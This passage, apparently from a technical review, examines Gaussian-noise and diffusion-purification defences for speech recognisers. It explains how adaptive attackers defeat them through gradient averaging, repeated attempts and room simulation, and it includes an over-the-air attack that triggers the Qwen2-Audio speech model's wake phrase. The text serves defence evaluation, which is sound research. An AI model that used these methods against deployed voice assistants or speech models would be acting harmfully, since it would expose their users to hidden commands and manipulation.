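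*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the defence's usual settings. The researchers added white noise to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations in Indian English, at amplitudes (equivalent to σ) of 0.001, 0.009 and 0.017. The highest amplitude would give the example clip an SNR of about 9 dB. Their error rate ignores harmless differences such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".

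At the loudest setting, Whisper large-v3's error rate rose by 9.7 points to 16.2%. Parakeet reached 15.6% and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 reached 11.2%. Parrotlet-a, a recogniser built for Indian healthcare, had an error rate of only 7.7%, even though it uses the same encoder design as Whisper large-v3. Its decoder is a medical language model, and training on the right vocabulary may help it to guess words that the noise obscures. (Running a speech enhancer to remove the noise again made all four recognisers worse.)

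The loss of accuracy has shrunk, but a rise of nearly 10 points in a leading open recogniser's error rate is not negligible. It is also larger than you would expect from most noise benchmarks, which use everyday sounds. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports that music and everyday noise raised the newer Parakeet model's error rate from 1.9% to only 2.2% at 10 dB and 4.8% at 0 dB. Canary, another Nvidia recogniser, did slightly better with a little noise than with none, perhaps because its training data included so many noisy recordings.

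White noise is harder on recognisers than everyday noise because it has equal energy at all frequencies. Speech has most of its energy in the lower ones, so white noise can cover the weak high-frequency sounds that distinguish an "s" from an "f" even when the recording's overall SNR is fairly good. In Chondhekar and colleagues' recordings, hospital background noise at 10 dB left Whisper with an error rate of 8.8%, about half its rate with the loudest white noise. Shah and colleagues also estimated sound quality with two automatic measures. On average, white noise scored worse than all four collections of everyday noise at every SNR, and white noise at 20 dB scored about as badly as the worst of those collections at 10 dB.

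### Who loses the most

Noise with a fixed σ affects quiet speakers more than loud ones, which an average error rate doesn't show. At σ = 0.01, the example clip has an SNR of 14 dB. If the speech reaches the microphone at half that amplitude, because the speaker is quieter or further away, the SNR drops to 8 dB. At a quarter of the amplitude, it is 2 dB. The defender can avoid this by bringing every recording to the same loudness before adding noise. Making a quiet recording louder also scales up any adversarial perturbation, but the perturbation doesn't grow relative to the speech. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), adjusting the loudness of 500 recordings made no clear difference to the error rate.

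Adjusting the loudness doesn't make up for a poor recording. The recordings in *RIR-Mega-Speech* sound as if they were made in an echoing room. After adjusting their loudness, the researchers added white noise at 10 to 15 dB, which is what the example clip gets at σ of roughly 0.009 to 0.016. The error rate rose from 8% to 31%. Whisper small had an error rate slightly below 31% on clean audiobook recordings with added noise as loud as the speech. The recordings differ too much for an exact comparison, but echo and noise together seem to raise the error rate far more than a test on studio-quality speech would suggest.

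Recordings that already contain noise have a similar problem. Adding defensive noise as loud as the background noise lowers the SNR by 3 dB. The lower the SNR already is, the more errors this adds. For the newer Parakeet model under everyday noise, lowering the SNR from 10 to 5 dB raises the error rate by half a percentage point, whereas lowering it from 0 to −5 dB raises it by more than seven.

The evidence on accents is more mixed, and most of it comes from tests with everyday noise. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built around a language model, had the most even error rates across accents on clean speech. With noise at 10 dB, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for speakers with an Indian accent but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers. A defender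 who checked only clean speech, or only the average error rate, would miss this widening gap.

For most of the recognisers, the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups was smaller at 0 dB than on clean recordings. A smaller ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in percentage points. On clean recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of about three. If noise added three points to each, the ratio would fall to about two, but the gap would still be 5.7 points and both groups would be worse off.

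*PAREDA* (2026) found that white noise made every recogniser it tested less accurate on research discussions among speakers with different accents, though speeding up the speech by half reduced accuracy more. The effect of white noise also varies by language. Shah and colleagues' white-noise score for Whisper large-v2 was 2.9 on English and 5.5 on Spanish, compared with 9.6 and 25.8 for Whisper base.

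Speech recognition is even less accurate in languages with less training data, so added noise can more easily make it unusable. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) trained Whisper models further on Javanese and Sundanese, and the smaller models again lost more accuracy when the researchers added noise. In one set of results, Whisper tiny's error rate rose from 60% on clean speech to 72% at 10 dB and 101% at 0 dB. A defender who tunes σ on English audiobooks could easily choose a noise level that makes such a recogniser useless.

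## How does an attacker who expects the noise get through?

An attacker who expects the noise looks for a perturbation that works on most noisy copies of a recording, rather than on the recording itself. The usual method is to compute the gradient on several noisy copies at each step and follow the average. Researchers have used this method, or a simpler one, to break most of the random defences they have tested in image classifiers. Speech recognisers that add noise are vulnerable too, although the attacker usually needs a louder perturbation.

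### Three tests with different attackers

A paper that reports how well noise stops an attack may have used any of three tests, which differ in the gradient the attacker follows at each step. As before, x is the recording, δ the perturbation, η the defender's noise and g the gradient of the attacker's loss.

| Test | Gradient the attacker follows |
|---|---|
| Static attack | g(x + δ), with no noise |
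| Single-draw attack | g(x + δ + η), with one fresh draw of noise |
| Gradient averaging | the mean of g(x + δ + η) over m fresh draws |

A static attack ignores the defence. In a single-draw attack, the attacker runs the noisy model and follows the resulting gradient. Researchers can run this test by accident if they leave the noise on during an ordinary attack. If the attack fails, they may conclude that the defence is strong when the gradients were just too erratic to follow. Gradient averaging, usually called expectation over transformation (EOT) in papers, removes most of that problem.

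The attacker doesn't have to predict the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the model and the distribution of the noise, but not the values the defender will draw. For the noise defence, knowing the distribution means knowing σ.

### Why averaging works

The attacker tries to make the loss small on average over the noise:

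minimise E[ℓ(x + δ + η)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over all possible draws of η. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging over m draws. The draws should be fresh at each step, because a perturbation fitted to one set of draws may fail on others.

Noise changes the gradient's direction, but the gradients at different noisy copies probably have something in common. A recogniser that transcribes nearly all the copies correctly must respond to much the same speech features in each, so a change that disturbs those features should make most of the copies harder to transcribe. Averaging the gradients keeps the part they share and cancels much of the rest. The resulting perturbation is fitted to the whole neighbourhood of x instead of a single point.

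For a simple example, suppose the shared part has length 1 and each draw adds a random part of length 4. In 80,000 dimensions, the random part is almost exactly at right angles to the shared part. Averaging over m independent draws leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the random part to 4/√m. The cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is then

1 / √(1 + 16/m)

The cosine is 0.24 for one draw, 0.71 for 16 and 0.93 for 100. For a small step of fixed length, it also equals the step's progress as a fraction of the best possible. A step based on a single draw therefore makes about a quarter of the best possible progress, nearly 70 times as much as a step in a random direction typically would.

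An attack that takes many small steps averages the noise even if nobody designed it to. After 16 steps with one draw each, the shared parts add up to 16 and the random parts to 4 × √16, which is also 16. The total movement therefore has a cosine of 0.71, the same as one step that averages 16 draws. (This assumes that the shared part hardly changes over those steps, which is reasonable only if they are small.)

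### What happened to random defences for images

Athalye and colleagues say a defence relies on "obfuscated gradients" when it makes the gradient hard to follow but doesn't remove the perturbations that would fool the model. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly.

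One of the broken defences randomly switches off some of the network's neurons. Its inventors had tested it only against a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten random draws at each step and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another defence resizes each image at random and pads it with a random border. Its inventors had tried an attack that used a small fixed set of these changes, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered a larger version of the attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was overfitted to the fixed set. When they drew from the full range of changes, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten of ten trials.

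Many of these attacks don't need to average several draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks with only one draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. Against random resizing and padding, the attack still succeeded every time, with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Against the defence that switches off neurons, it needed 500 instead of 5,000. The noise averages out across steps, as in the example above. An ordinary attack may look weak against a random defence only because someone stopped it too early or used steps that were too large.

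Averaging gradients over several noise draws did help when the Gaussian noise was strong. Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers that take a majority vote over 500 noisy copies of each image, and tried to make them choose a particular wrong label by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 gradient computations, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, and 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. At σ = 0.25, single draws worked well given enough steps.

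Even the better attack failed on more than half the images at σ = 0.5. An image of the usual size for these classifiers has about 150,000 values, so the largest allowed perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 12, or 24σ. The 35 dB perturbation in the example clip is 25σ long when σ = 0.01. Images and speech differ too much for the success rate to carry over, but the result suggests that noise at this relative strength can make attacks meaningfully harder, at least for an attacker with a limited budget. For speech, Olivier and Raj found that averaging 16 draws raised a noise-defended recogniser's error rate only modestly, from 29% to 34% at 35 dB.

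More complicated randomness has mostly delayed attackers. BaRT, a defence that combines up to 25 kinds of random change to an image, lasted three years. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) described an attack that left even a carefully tuned defence of this type with almost no robustness. The main difficulty for the attacker was that gradients varied widely between random draws, so the attack used optimisation methods that cope better with that kind of noise.

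*DRIFT* (2025) also reports that adaptive attacks cut BaRT's accuracy to less than 10% on two classifiers, while its own new defence kept accuracy above 50%. The new defence's inventors ran these tests, using 40-step attacks. Several of the broken defences had also done well in their inventors' tests, so it's too early to say whether this one will withstand later attacks.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a speech defence that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The paper similarly concludes from this example that adding randomness to a defence rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

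### A model that ignores the noise gets less protection from it

Gao and colleagues also found that any defender who trains a model to cope with added noise faces a trade-off between accuracy and protection. They argue that this type of defence protects less as the model gains invariance, meaning that the noise changes its output less. If the output were exactly the same with and without the noise, the noise would not affect accuracy on clean inputs, but it would not hinder an attack either.

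They prove this for a simple classifier that sorts numbers into two groups. One group is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best rule is to check whether the number is above zero. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, so it shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. The attacker can move each input by up to ε. The table gives the results of their formulas for ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

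| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added, rule unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, rule refitted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The middle column shows that the noise never helped in absolute terms, since the classifier gets fewer answers right under attack with the noise (61%) than without it (69%). The noise appears to help at first in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. That surviving share rises only because the noise has already made the classifier wrong about many of the inputs that the attack would have changed. Refitting the rule removes some of the gain, and voting removes the rest. Any success rate that leaves out inputs the model got wrong before the attack can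 mislead in the same way.

The example has only one dimension, so noise can't change the gradient's direction, which is a large part of how noise stops static attacks. The attacker in the example already knows which way to push, so it is a fair model of the best adaptive attack, but not of the imperfect attacks people can actually run.

Their experiments on real images show the same pattern. When they added noise at σ of 0.3 or more to a classifier that had not trained on it, an attack aimed at a particular label almost never worked. After they trained the classifier on noisy images, it recognised them much better, but the attack also worked much more often. Testing the noise defence on a model that has not trained on noise can therefore overstate how well the model will resist attack once it has been trained to handle the noise.

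### What the attacker pays

Averaging takes more computation. With 16 draws of the noise at each step, Olivier and Raj's two-minute attack on Whisper would take about half an hour if the draws ran one after another. A graphics card can process many draws at once, which shortens the attack.

Athalye and colleagues argue that the extra computing time an attack needs shouldn't count as robustness. If attacks succeed against two defences, taking ten seconds against one and one second against the other, they consider the two defences equally robust. That is reasonable for an attacker who prepares a file in advance and can use it many times. Computing time matters more to someone who wants to alter live speech, because half an hour of preparation is too slow for a conversation.

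The attacker usually also has to make the perturbation louder, so that it still works when the random noise is unfavourable. Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks, which averaged over 16 noise draws, needed an SNR of 15 dB or lower against a noise-defended DeepSpeech 2, compared with 27 dB against the undefended model. At 15 dB the perturbation has about four times the amplitude it has at 27 dB, and is loud enough for most people to hear.

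Whether this loudness deters an attacker depends on who is listening. Someone jailbreaking a speech language model or attacking a voice assistant in an empty room is usually alone with it and doesn't care how the recording sounds. On a platform that screens uploads by transcribing them, people will listen to the recording, but they may blame the perturbation on a bad microphone. Loudness is a real obstacle when the person harmed by the attack must not notice it, such as when an attacker hides a command in a song that the owner of a voice assistant is playing.

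### Trying the same recording again

Random noise also gives the attacker something that a fixed model doesn't, which is a fresh chance with every attempt. If an attacked recording works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A defence that stops 95% of attempts may therefore do little to stop someone who can keep trying.

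Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after the way children keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on an image classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies. For each test image, they recorded the classifier's answers on 100,000 noisy copies and calculated how often a vote over n of them would be wrong. They compared this with a version that uses the same fixed noise for every image. Under repeated attempts, the random version did worse for every n they tried, including the usual 100. Using more copies makes each vote more consistent, so the defence is weakest when it uses a single noisy run.

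The formula overstates the danger when attempts aren't independent. Suppose 5% of a set of attacked recordings work on every draw of the noise and the other 95% never work. The average success rate is 5%, but twenty attempts with each recording still succeed for only 5% of them. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence. A service can also lock an account after several suspicious requests, so the attacker may never get twenty attempts.

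(An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't have to rely on luck. They can test each perturbation on thousands of noise draws at home, and send only one that nearly always works.)

The defender could remove the randomness by using the same noise every time. Lucas and colleagues found that this reduced protection only slightly for a classifier that votes over at least five noisy copies, even when the attacker knew the noise. From this and similar tests on two other defences, they conclude that the protection comes mainly from combining or cleaning up the copies rather than from unpredictability.

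This doesn't carry over to a recogniser that runs only once. If the attacker knows the fixed noise η₀, the defended model is the original model run on the recording x + η₀, so an ordinary attack should work. One of Lucas and colleagues' own results suggests that unpredictability matters more in this case. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. Under attack, it was 88% accurate with random noise and 67% accurate with a single fixed draw. Alternating between two draws raised accuracy to 83%, and alternating among three did as well as fully random noise.

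A compromise is to derive the noise from the recording with a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same noise. Resending the identical file would then achieve nothing, but the attacker could easily get around this by changing one sample by an inaudible amount, which would produce completely new noise.

### The case for keeping the randomness

The best argument for the defence is that noise slows attackers who can't compute gradients. A black-box attacker often makes a small change to the recording and checks whether the model's score moves the right way. Without noise, one pair of queries is enough for this check. If the noise typically moves the score ten times as much as the attacker's change does, the attacker would need to average about 200 pairs before the effect of the change was even as large as the remaining randomness.

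Combined with a limit on queries, this could make such an attack impractical. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps here, as do Gao and colleagues. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary for a wider audience, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that these defences work against white-box attackers. But they think the noise makes it hard for someone with few queries to find a perturbation that works consistently. They make an exception for randomized smoothing because it can certify a model's output.

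The advantage has limits. Gao and colleagues point out that a black-box attacker may be able to work out what the defender does to the input and then do the averaging on their own computer. For the noise defence, the attacker only has to find σ, although they would still need a substitute for the model. A query limit also has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, or the attacker can open more.

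Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge a random defence by its average output over many runs, so that an attacker gets no credit for one lucky draw. By that standard, the 10 to 30 draws that most evaluations use may be too few. The standard makes sense if the defender averages many runs before acting. With a single run, though, the lucky draw is the model's actual output, and a voice assistant could unlock a door that its average output would have kept locked.

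### Attacks that already survive a room

Attackers who want to play a perturbation through a loudspeaker have long faced a similar problem, because each room adds its own echoes and the attacker doesn't know where the sound will play. Echoes, unlike added noise, alter the perturbation itself, but the attacker can deal with both by simulating many possible conditions and minimising the average loss.

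Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser with perturbations computed using 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested them in 100 new ones. The attacks produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time in the new rooms. The recogniser got every word of an unaltered recording right only 31% of the time in those rooms, about half as often.

The perturbations again had to be louder. Every listener heard noise in these recordings, compared with 6% who heard it in clean ones. When Qin and colleagues hid the perturbations under the masking threshold as far as they could, 83% of listeners still heard noise, and the success rate dropped to about 50%. The attacks worked in simulated rooms but did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

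*Imperio* got its attacks to work through a real loudspeaker, but not reliably. The attackers drew a new simulated room every ten steps, varying its size, its echo and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The simplest version of the attack took about 80 minutes to run 2,000 steps on ten seconds of audio with an ordinary processor. For each setting, they made 20 attacked speech recordings and played each one five times. Up to five of the 20 produced the exact target phrase in the room with the least echo, and two or fewer did with more echo. The perturbations were loud, with average SNRs of about 3 to 8 dB measured over short stretches.

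Even a success rate of five in 20 can be enough for an attacker, who needs only one recording that works and can test candidates beforehand. One recording worked even from outside an office with the door open.

Knowing the room in advance hardly helped the attacker. For speech, attacks computed for rooms in general had a lower word error rate on the target phrase than attacks tailored to the test room (42% against 65%), and five exact successes instead of two. Across speech, music and birdsong, each version had six exact successes out of 60. So an attacker can do about as well by preparing for a wide range of conditions as by measuring the one they will face. Not knowing exactly what random noise a defender will add may not be much of an obstacle either.

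*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* applied the same idea to Qwen2-Audio, an open speech language model. The attackers computed a four-second burst of noise to make the model respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen". While computing the burst, they varied it in up to three ways: shifting it in time, adding random noise and blanking out random frequency bands. They then played it from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model.

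| Variation used while computing the attack | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and random noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and blanked frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Preparing for noise was not enough on its own to make the attack work in a real room, but it turned an attack that usually worked into one that always did. The random noise was uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, so its standard deviation was about 0.0115, slightly more than the σ = 0.01 a defender might use. The attack was therefore already optimised against roughly the noise that the defence would add. It could also be very loud, with samples of up to 0.1. The success rates come from ten model outputs per setting, so they are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with other phrases, rooms or devices.

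Telling the model to ignore background noise didn't help, and the attack still worked every time. Three changes to the recorded audio did stop it completely, none of which the attackers had prepared for:

- Changing the sample rate by 20% or more in either direction.
- Removing noise at full strength. At 75% strength or less, the attack worked every time.
- Compressing and rebuilding the sound with EnCodec, a neural network that does a similar job to MP3.

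The original file, which had not been played over the air, was harder to stop. It still worked every time after a 20% change in sample rate. EnCodec stopped it at four of the five compression levels, but at the highest-quality level, the file still worked half the time.

These are static tests, much like the early tests of random noise, and the researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the changes could prepare for them. In their own experiments, a perturbation computed without time shifts failed when they shifted it, but one computed with time shifts still worked. EnCodec may be harder to prepare for than a time shift, but nobody can tell from a test in which the attacker didn't prepare for it.

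## Can a recogniser be made to tolerate more noise?

Louder noise forces an attacker to use a louder perturbation, so a defender wants to add as much noise as the recogniser can tolerate. DeepSpeech 2 tolerates very little, getting most words wrong at σ = 0.02 even without an attack. In the most thorough attempt to improve this, Olivier and Raj trained the recogniser on noisy speech, filtered out the noise before transcription, and combined the transcripts of 16 noisy copies. Other researchers have since replaced the filter with a neural network that removes the noise. Their results look better, but some of the tests are hard to trust.

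### Training, filtering and voting

Olivier and Raj started with a DeepSpeech 2 model trained on clean audiobooks. They trained it for one more pass through the data with Gaussian noise added, at the σ they planned to use in the defence. This took much less time than training on noisy speech from the beginning and worked at least as well.

The filter suits a defender who can't retrain the recogniser. It dates from 1996 and estimates ξ, the ratio of speech power to noise power, in each frequency band at each moment. In its usual form, it then multiplies the band by

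ξ / (1 + ξ)

This hardly changes a band where speech dominates, halves one where speech and noise are equally strong, and almost silences one that contains only noise. Olivier and Raj also tried a neural network that cleans up speech. It did worse, probably because it had learned to remove everyday noise rather than Gaussian noise.

Combining transcripts should help because the noise differs in each copy, and so do many of the mistakes. But voting on whole sentences fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose the speaker says "call the doctor at nine", and the recogniser transcribes five noisy copies.

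| Copy | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call | the | doctor | at | night |
| 2 | all | the | doctor | at | nine |
| 3 | call | a | doctor | at | nine |
| 4 | call | the | daughter | at | nine |
| 5 | call | the | doctor | (gap) | nine |
| Most common | call | the | doctor | at | nine |

Suppose five transcripts of a short sentence each get a different word wrong. A vote on whole sentences is then a five-way tie between wrong answers, but a vote on each word gives the correct sentence, because every correct word wins four votes to one. Real sentences are longer and can go wrong in more ways, which is why 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. At σ = 0.01, a vote on whole sentences over 100 copies left the error rate at 27%, the same as for a single copy.

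To vote by word, the software has to work out which words belong in the same column, which takes some care, as copy 5 shows. Olivier and Raj used ROVER, a program that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER takes one transcript as a base and adds the others one at a time, looking for the alignment that needs the fewest substitutions, insertions and deletions and taking into account when each word occurs in the recording. It then picks the most frequent entry in each column, counting a gap as an entry.

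They also tried averaging DeepSpeech 2's letter scores over 100 copies before turning them into text. This helped only slightly, and they warn that it could be risky under attack. A perturbation can produce extremely high scores in a few copies, which would dominate the average, whereas in a vote each copy counts once.

The table gives word error rates on clean speech, for which the undefended DeepSpeech 2 scored 9.7%.

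| Added to DeepSpeech 2 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 27% | 63% |
| Noise and voting | 20% | 50% |
| Noise and filter | 17% | 33% |
| Noise, filter and voting | 14% | 26% |
| Noise and noisy training | 11% | 16% |
| Noise, noisy training and voting | 9% | 12% |

Training on noisy speech helped most. With voting added, the defended recogniser at σ = 0.01 was slightly more accurate than the undefended one. Adding the filter to a noise-trained model gave no further improvement. Żelasko and colleagues got only 14.7% from a retrained DeepSpeech 2 at the same noise level, possibly because they trained on noise levels from 0 to 0.3, most of them far louder than the defence would use.

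Voting helped less than the example suggests. If each copy got 73% of words right and the mistakes were independent, a vote over 16 copies would leave at most about 4% of words wrong. The actual figure was 20%, and 32 copies did no better. So most of the errors must recur from copy to copy, presumably because the noise hides the same quiet sounds every time.

Newer recognisers may not need these repairs at moderate noise levels. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) transcribed 1,000 audiobook recordings with Whisper large-v3. The error rate was 3.9% without noise and 3.2% with noise at σ = 0.01.

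### What the repairs gained under attack

Olivier and Raj ran their attacks on 100 recordings. The attacker knew about the defence and averaged the gradient over 16 draws of the noise at each step. The middle columns of the table give error rates under an untargeted attack, capped at 100%. The last column gives the SNR at which a targeted attack succeeded, so a lower figure is better for the defender.

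| DeepSpeech 2 | No attack | 35 dB attack | 25 dB attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Noisy training only (σ = 0.01) | 12% | 50% | 82% | 19 dB |
| Noise only, σ = 0.01 | 34% | 58% | 84% | 15 dB |
| Noise and noisy training, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 57% | 14 dB |
| The same with voting | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| Noise, noisy training and voting, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
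| Noise, filter and voting, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 60% | 10 dB |

The targeted attack still worked against every version, with the recogniser outputting nearly all of the attacker's words, but the attacker had to use a louder perturbation. A perturbation at an SNR of 8 dB has about nine times the amplitude of one at 27 dB. The defender's noise has about the same SNRs in the example clip, so the perturbation had to be about as loud as that noise.

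Protection against untargeted attacks was weaker. A 25 dB perturbation, which people would typically struggle to hear, still spoiled about 60% of the words, and doubling the noise level didn't help. Olivier and Raj say their strongest defence withstands all attacks with inaudible noise, but this is fair only for attacks that aim at a particular phrase.

Voting improved accuracy on clean speech but did not help against the attack. This makes sense because all 16 copies contain the perturbation. If it causes the same mistake in most of them, voting selects that mistake.

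Gao and colleagues argue that noise protects a model less once the model has learned to ignore it. These results only partly fit that argument. Adding noise at run time still reduced the noise-trained recogniser's error rate under the 35 dB attack from 50% to 30%, and it forced the targeted attacker to make the perturbation 5 dB louder. Perhaps one pass of noisy training was too little to make the recogniser ignore the noise, or a longer attack would have removed the benefit.

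Gradient averaging accounted for only five points of the 34% error rate at σ = 0.02. The attack without averaging was also prepared for noise, since it ran against the noisy model with a fresh draw of the noise at each of its 50 steps. The five points therefore don't measure the full benefit of preparing for noise. Comparison with a static attack, computed on the model without noise, would have been a better test of that benefit.

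The result for the filter also needs some caution. The filtered version at σ = 0.01 seems to have withstood the targeted attack better than the noise-trained one, with 10 dB against 14 dB. But the attackers didn't compute the filter's true gradient. They pretended that the filter passed the recording through unchanged, and an attacker who did the calculation properly might get by with a quieter perturbation. (MP3 compression, which adds no random noise at all, lowered the SNR of the targeted attack to 16 dB and hardly affected clean speech.)

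Training on noise gives much less protection if the defender adds none at run time. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four types of recogniser with and without background noise, echo and small changes in speed. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 300 recordings for each. Against the recognisers trained with noise, the attack produced the exact target phrase 74% to 100% of the time. In the best of the four cases, training with noise lowered the success rate from 88% to 74% and made the perturbation about 3 dB louder. For a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0, training with noise made no difference, but training on speed changes alone made the perturbation 6 dB louder. Variety in the training data may therefore matter as much as noise.

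### Removing the noise with a learned model

Instead of teaching the recogniser to cope with noise, a defender can add the noise and then have another network remove it. The defended model becomes

f(D(x + η))

where D is a denoiser that has learned to remove Gaussian noise. This is called denoised smoothing when the defender also combines many noisy copies. Its attraction is that f can be any existing model, with no retraining.

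AudioPure, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced, uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to clean recordings in many small steps and teach a network to estimate the noise at each step. Running all the steps backwards from pure noise then generates new speech. AudioPure goes only a few steps into the noise and comes back. After n steps, the recording x has become

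xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₙ falls from 1 towards 0 as n grows. In the 200-step model that AudioPure uses, one step adds about as much noise as σ = 0.01, three steps as much as σ = 0.024 and ten steps as much as σ = 0.074. The default is three.

Wu and colleagues used a purifier, AudioPure, to protect a classifier that recognises spoken digits from zero to nine in one-second clips. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD, changing each sample by up to 0.002, and computed gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Without a defence, the attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%. With AudioPure, accuracy was 97% without an attack and 84% under attack, and it hardly fell further when the attacker averaged over more noise draws. A classifier trained on attacked recordings got 71% under attack.

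The best number of diffusion steps depends on the attack. Against a ten-step attack at the 0.002 limit, one diffusion step gave the highest accuracy (94%) and ten gave only 67%, because the extra noise destroyed parts of the speech that the model couldn't restore. At eight times that limit, one diffusion step gave 0% and five gave 69%. A defender doesn't know in advance how loud the attack will be, so choosing the number of steps involves the same trade-off as choosing σ.

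In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) try to avoid the trade-off by choosing the purification strength for each recording. They protect a detector that distinguishes real voices from synthetic ones, and heavy purification can erase the traces it uses. Their system first purifies a recording lightly. If the detector's score hardly changes, the system uses the original recording, and if the score changes a lot, it purifies the recording much more strongly. They report that the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it.

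### Does removing the noise add any protection?

AudioPure's 84% is doubtful because the attacker may not have had accurate gradients. Computing the exact gradient of a diffusion model requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every step. Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure with the adjoint method, which saves memory by using a numerical solver to reconstruct those results while working backwards. The original tests of DiffPure, the image defence that AudioPure adapts to sound, used the same method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this method because the gradient is only as accurate as the solver. *ADBM* (2024) reports an attack on DiffPure that used exact gradients, many steps and many noise draws at each step. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack fell to 46%, compared with the 71% its inventors had reported. AudioPure takes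 only three diffusion steps, so an attacker should be able to compute its exact gradient fairly easily, and its accuracy may well fall too.

Bai and colleagues' tests of AudioPure on speaker verification, where a model decides whether two recordings come from the same person, give another reason for doubt. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the model accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. The attacks had SNRs above 30 dB, and AudioPure ran for one step.

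| Defence | No attack | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 69.4% | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

Nearly all of the AudioPure purifier's protection against the static attack came from the noise it adds. When Bai and colleagues switched off the denoising, the error rate under attack rose only from 3.9% to 4.1%.

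AudioPure seems far better than plain noise against the adaptive attack. But the purified audio scored almost the same as the noisy audio on every measure of sound quality, so a single step apparently removed very little noise. If both defences pass nearly the same sound to the recogniser, a perturbation that beats one should usually beat the other. The most likely explanation is that the attacker had trouble following the gradient through the diffusion model. Testing AudioPure on the perturbations that beat plain noise would be an easy way to check this.

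There is less evidence for whole sentences than for digits. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the same pretrained diffusion model in front of DeepSpeech and tested it on 900 sentences. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate was between 71% and 94%, depending on sentence length, and two diffusion steps reduced it to zero. But the attack was static, and plain noise also stops static attacks. Character accuracy on clean speech fell from between 78% and 86% to about 66%, and on attacked speech it reached only 40% to 46%. A diffusion model trained on longer and more varied speech might reduce accuracy less.

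### Training the denoiser against attacks

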